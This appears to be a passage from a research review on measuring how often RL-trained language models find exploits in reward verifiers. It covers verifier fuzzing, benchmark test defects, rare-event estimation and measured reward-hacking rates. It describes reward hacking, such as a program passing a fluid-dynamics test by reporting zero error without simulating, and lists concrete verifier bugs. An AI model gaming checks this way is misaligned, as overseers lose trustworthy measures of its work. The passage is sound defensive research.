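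The forecasts were also worse where rare exploits matter most. For software patches, SPLIT predicted the success of an accept-or-reject threshold with an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a fitted power law. When the system instead submitted the highest-scoring patch, SPLIT's error was 3.3 points and the power law's was 1.6. A small pilot also gives only a weak bound on density. A pilot with 32 samples from each of 70 tasks has 2,240 samples, so even if none were exploits, the density could still be 0.13%.

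### Testing the verifier with constructed cases

Before the model produces any exploits, a developer can also look for them by *fuzzing* the verifier, which means feeding it many awkward inputs to expose its bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed verifiers for mathematics answers, JSON tool calls, and short programs. For each task, Ray wrote one verifier with deliberate bugs and a stricter one, then gave both the same constructed answers.

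| Verifier with deliberate bugs | Typical bug | Wrong cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | takes the first number anywhere in the answer | 83% |
| Tool calls | checks that the required fields exist, but not their values | 87% |
| Programs | runs only the visible tests, or accepts printed text | 56% |

The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong cases. Ray added the strict checks one at a time to measure the effect of each. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong cases accepted from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison reduced it to zero. Ray also ran a search that received only the verifier's reward as feedback. It found an exploit of the faulty mathematics verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, although it searched a fixed pool of answer templates that already contained exploits.

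Ray then tested three existing open-source verifiers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases. All ten gave the right value in ordinary prose but not in the final-answer format Ray required, so whether they are exploits depends on what the developer wants. A JSON verifier accepted none of 80 wrong cases, but only because it could not parse them, so the result is no evidence that it would catch a well-formed wrong answer.

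Each of these percentages is a share of the cases Ray chose to write, not an exploit density. Adding more cases of a kind the verifier rejects would lower the percentage without changing the verifier. Density also depends on how often the model produces each kind of answer. If a verifier accepts 83% of a family of wrong answers that the model produces once in 10,000 draws, the family adds 0.0083 percentage points to exploit density. Another verifier might reject 99 of 100 listed cases, but if the one it accepts makes up 5% of the model's output, the density is at least 5%.

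Lyu and colleagues therefore measured both factors of exposure. They tested each judge with the exact string that appeared most often in a family of degenerate answers, because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ from its average over the family by up to 67 percentage points. They then drew 16 answers to each of 250 problems from the model and counted how often each pattern appeared, adding a small correction so that unseen patterns did not get a rate of zero. With 4,000 draws, the standard form of this correction gives an unseen pattern a rate of about 0.0125%. The true rate could be far lower, so the estimate is mostly useful for patterns that do occur.

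A developer can turn fuzzing into a density estimate by running the weak and strict verifiers on the model's own outputs. The share of outputs that the weak verifier accepts and the strict one rejects estimates the density of exploits that the strict verifier can detect. Constructed cases are still useful before reinforcement learning, because patterns that the base model almost never produces may become common during training.

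### What an audit of hidden tests found

Verifiers can also contain unplanned errors. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present ReviveBench, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to grade coding agents on repairing old software or writing engineering programs from specifications. While building and checking the benchmark, they recorded 28 defects in those tests. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work.

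One of the two came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, a program could pass with 12, even if the test had proved the remaining circuit wrong. The other was in a fluid-dynamics task, where a 134-line program with no simulation computed the formulas printed in the specification and reported an error of exactly zero. After the researchers renamed one of its outputs, it passed every check, because the test used the error the program reported instead of recalculating it.

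In an earlier version of the paper, the team concluded from the passing scores that the agents had written real fluid solvers, and it later withdrew the claim. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but passing the test did not require one.

The team used several methods to find defects that caused correct work to be rejected. It solved the tasks by the method each specification prescribed, which exposed four thresholds that the prescribed method could not meet. It also looked for cases where independently written programs agreed with one another but not with the reference answer. In one case, three models produced identical logs that differed from the reference, which was wrong.

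The counts do not show that false acceptances are one-twelfth as common as false rejections, because researchers have a reason to inspect a test when a strong model fails it, but a wrong program that passes usually attracts no attention. False rejections also matter for mild optimization, because they lower the good-to-exploit ratio.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some exploits are too rare to appear in any affordable sample. *Importance sampling* gets around this by drawing from an altered model that produces the exploit more often, then correcting for the change. Each exploit in the sample counts with the weight

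probability under the original model / probability under the altered model,

and everything else counts as zero. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original density.

Suppose exploits make up 0.1% of the original model's outputs and 50% of the altered model's, and the relative frequencies of different exploits are unchanged. Each exploit then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A hundred samples from the altered model contain about 50 exploits, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. Sampling from the original model would take about 100,000 samples to reach the same precision.

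The method becomes unreliable if the altered model makes only some of the exploits more common. Suppose it makes half of them common but halves the rate of the rest. About 97.5% of the time, a sample of 100 would contain none of the rarer exploits, and the estimate would be near 0.05%, half the true value. In most of the remaining cases, one would appear with a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to about 2%. The average over many such samples would be correct, but a developer normally has only one.

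*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating how often a particular token is a model's most likely next token when the inputs are random. Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and selected tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established those probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs per setting, while each method could use only 65,536.

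Their importance sampling methods shifted the inputs towards those that raised the target token's score. An alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the values that produce the token, so it does not need to find an input that produces it. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

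Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both approaches were better than ordinary sampling. Extrapolation could still be useful where searching fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. No feasible search finds an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how likely that hash is.

The ranking of methods also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a search that finds no triggering input returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through activation space in stages, each a little closer to the rare output.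 When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to estimate too high. A developer worried about severe exploits has reason to prefer overestimates.

### From rare inputs to rare outputs

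Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for a given input, so a rare output could only come from a rare input. Exploit density differs because the task is fixed and the model's outputs vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the probability of harmful replies to a fixed input. They made these replies more likely by adding a vector to a model's internal activations, and chose the vector's strength to give the most stable estimates. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

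Their repeated sampling also shows that a single answer reveals little. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had produced at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead. Their method trains the altered model to produce the rare event and limits the training when the importance weights become unstable. It can start without an example of the event. They tested more than 300 events on two models, one with about 120 million parameters and the other with 2.6 billion. For a group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient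 as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such rare events were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability on average.

That accuracy is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. Exploit density is harder to estimate for coding agents because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000.

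*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the unaltered model. The method generates many responses in stages. Between stages, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies responses from promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If a group holds 1% of the weight and the method continues it with ten copies, each copy carries 0.1%. The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, though poor groups make it less precise. A developer who later recognizes a new kind of exploit could also change the definition of the event and rescore the same samples.

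Another sampling approach, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), repeatedly modifies complete outputs and favours those with more extreme scores. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Small changes to an ordinary output may never produce an exploit that looks completely different.

### Forecasting the worst task

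Even if exploits are rare on most tasks, they may be common on a few, and a large deployment will include tasks worse than any in the developer's sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how bad the worst case will be as the number of queries grows. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to the score −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

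To forecast exploit density, the method would use tasks in place of queries. Suppose one task in 100 has an exploit density p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a density of at least 0.1%. With this tenfold increase in the number of tasks, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which means it is multiplied by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 6.9 × 0.75² ≈ 3.9, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 tasks is a density of about 2%.

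Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which a model can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test that counted any reply with the key information, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

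The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the forecast queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users start asking for different things.

### Exploit rates measured so far

Studies of recent models report exploit rates with different denominators, so their figures are not directly comparable. The table lists figures from earlier sections, with the figure for the Qwen Team's model converted from a share of all runs to a share of accepted runs.

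| Model and task | How the researchers identified exploits | Share of all attempts | Share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Team's model, software issues | sorted passing runs into clean and hacked | 28.57% | 41.5% |
| The same, with a task-quality check and monitoring | the same | 0.56% | 0.9% |
| o4-mini, arithmetic with an editable test | calculated the true reward exactly | not reported | 1.2% |
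| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, mathematics with a judge | looked for 14 families of degenerate answers | at most 0.01% | depends on the judge |

The figure for o4-mini comes from about 16,000 collected solutions, and the one for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 174,760 responses. The arithmetic result is the most reliable because a program can decide every case. For the Qwen Team's model, any hack the team failed to recognize counts as a clean pass, so the true share of exploits could be higher. The share could also be higher for the mathematics responses, which may contain exploits outside the 14 families.

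The worst-case exploit rate for best-of-n depends on the share of all attempts that are exploits. A satisficer's exploit rate is the share of accepted attempts that are exploits, which equals one minus the precision ceiling. If 0.56% of attempts are exploits, best-of-100 would return an exploit about 43% of the time if exploits always ranked highest. A satisficer using the same model would return one about 0.9% of the time. These calculations treat all tasks as alike, although tasks differ.

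### Unrecognized exploits, uneven tasks and changing models

All of these methods depend on recognizing exploits, so a clean sample of 30,000 draws limits only the exploits that the stronger check can detect. The limit is weakest when that check misses the same exploits as the score it is supposed to correct. If the check catches 90% of exploits in general but only 10% of those that fool the first judge, a clean sample of N draws bounds the density at 30/N instead of 3/N. Such overlap is plausible because the judges in Iyengar's mathematics data often made the same mistakes. A program that recalculates the result is less likely than a second judge to repeat the first judge's errors.

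Differences between tasks also weaken the rule of three. If a developer draws 100 solutions for each of 300 tasks and finds no exploits, the bound of 0.01% applies to the average over those 300 tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the sample size is only 300, so every accepted solution could be an exploit on as many as 1% of new tasks. To bound the average density on new tasks at 0.01%, the developer would need 30,000 different tasks with one draw each.

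A few tasks can have many exploits even when the average density is low. If one task in 1,000 has an exploit density of 10% and the rest have none, the average is 0.01%, but best-of-100 can return an exploit nearly every time on that one task. In Iyengar's programming data, the tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks and many on a few. The wording of a task can matter as much as its content. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

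An estimate also goes out of date when the model changes. When Iyengar used the oldest systems submitted to a software-engineering benchmark as a small pilot, every forecasting method badly underestimated what later systems could solve. Exploit rates can change just as much, because wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, and Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate does not determine when hacking takes over. An estimate made before training therefore cannot replace labelled samples taken during training.
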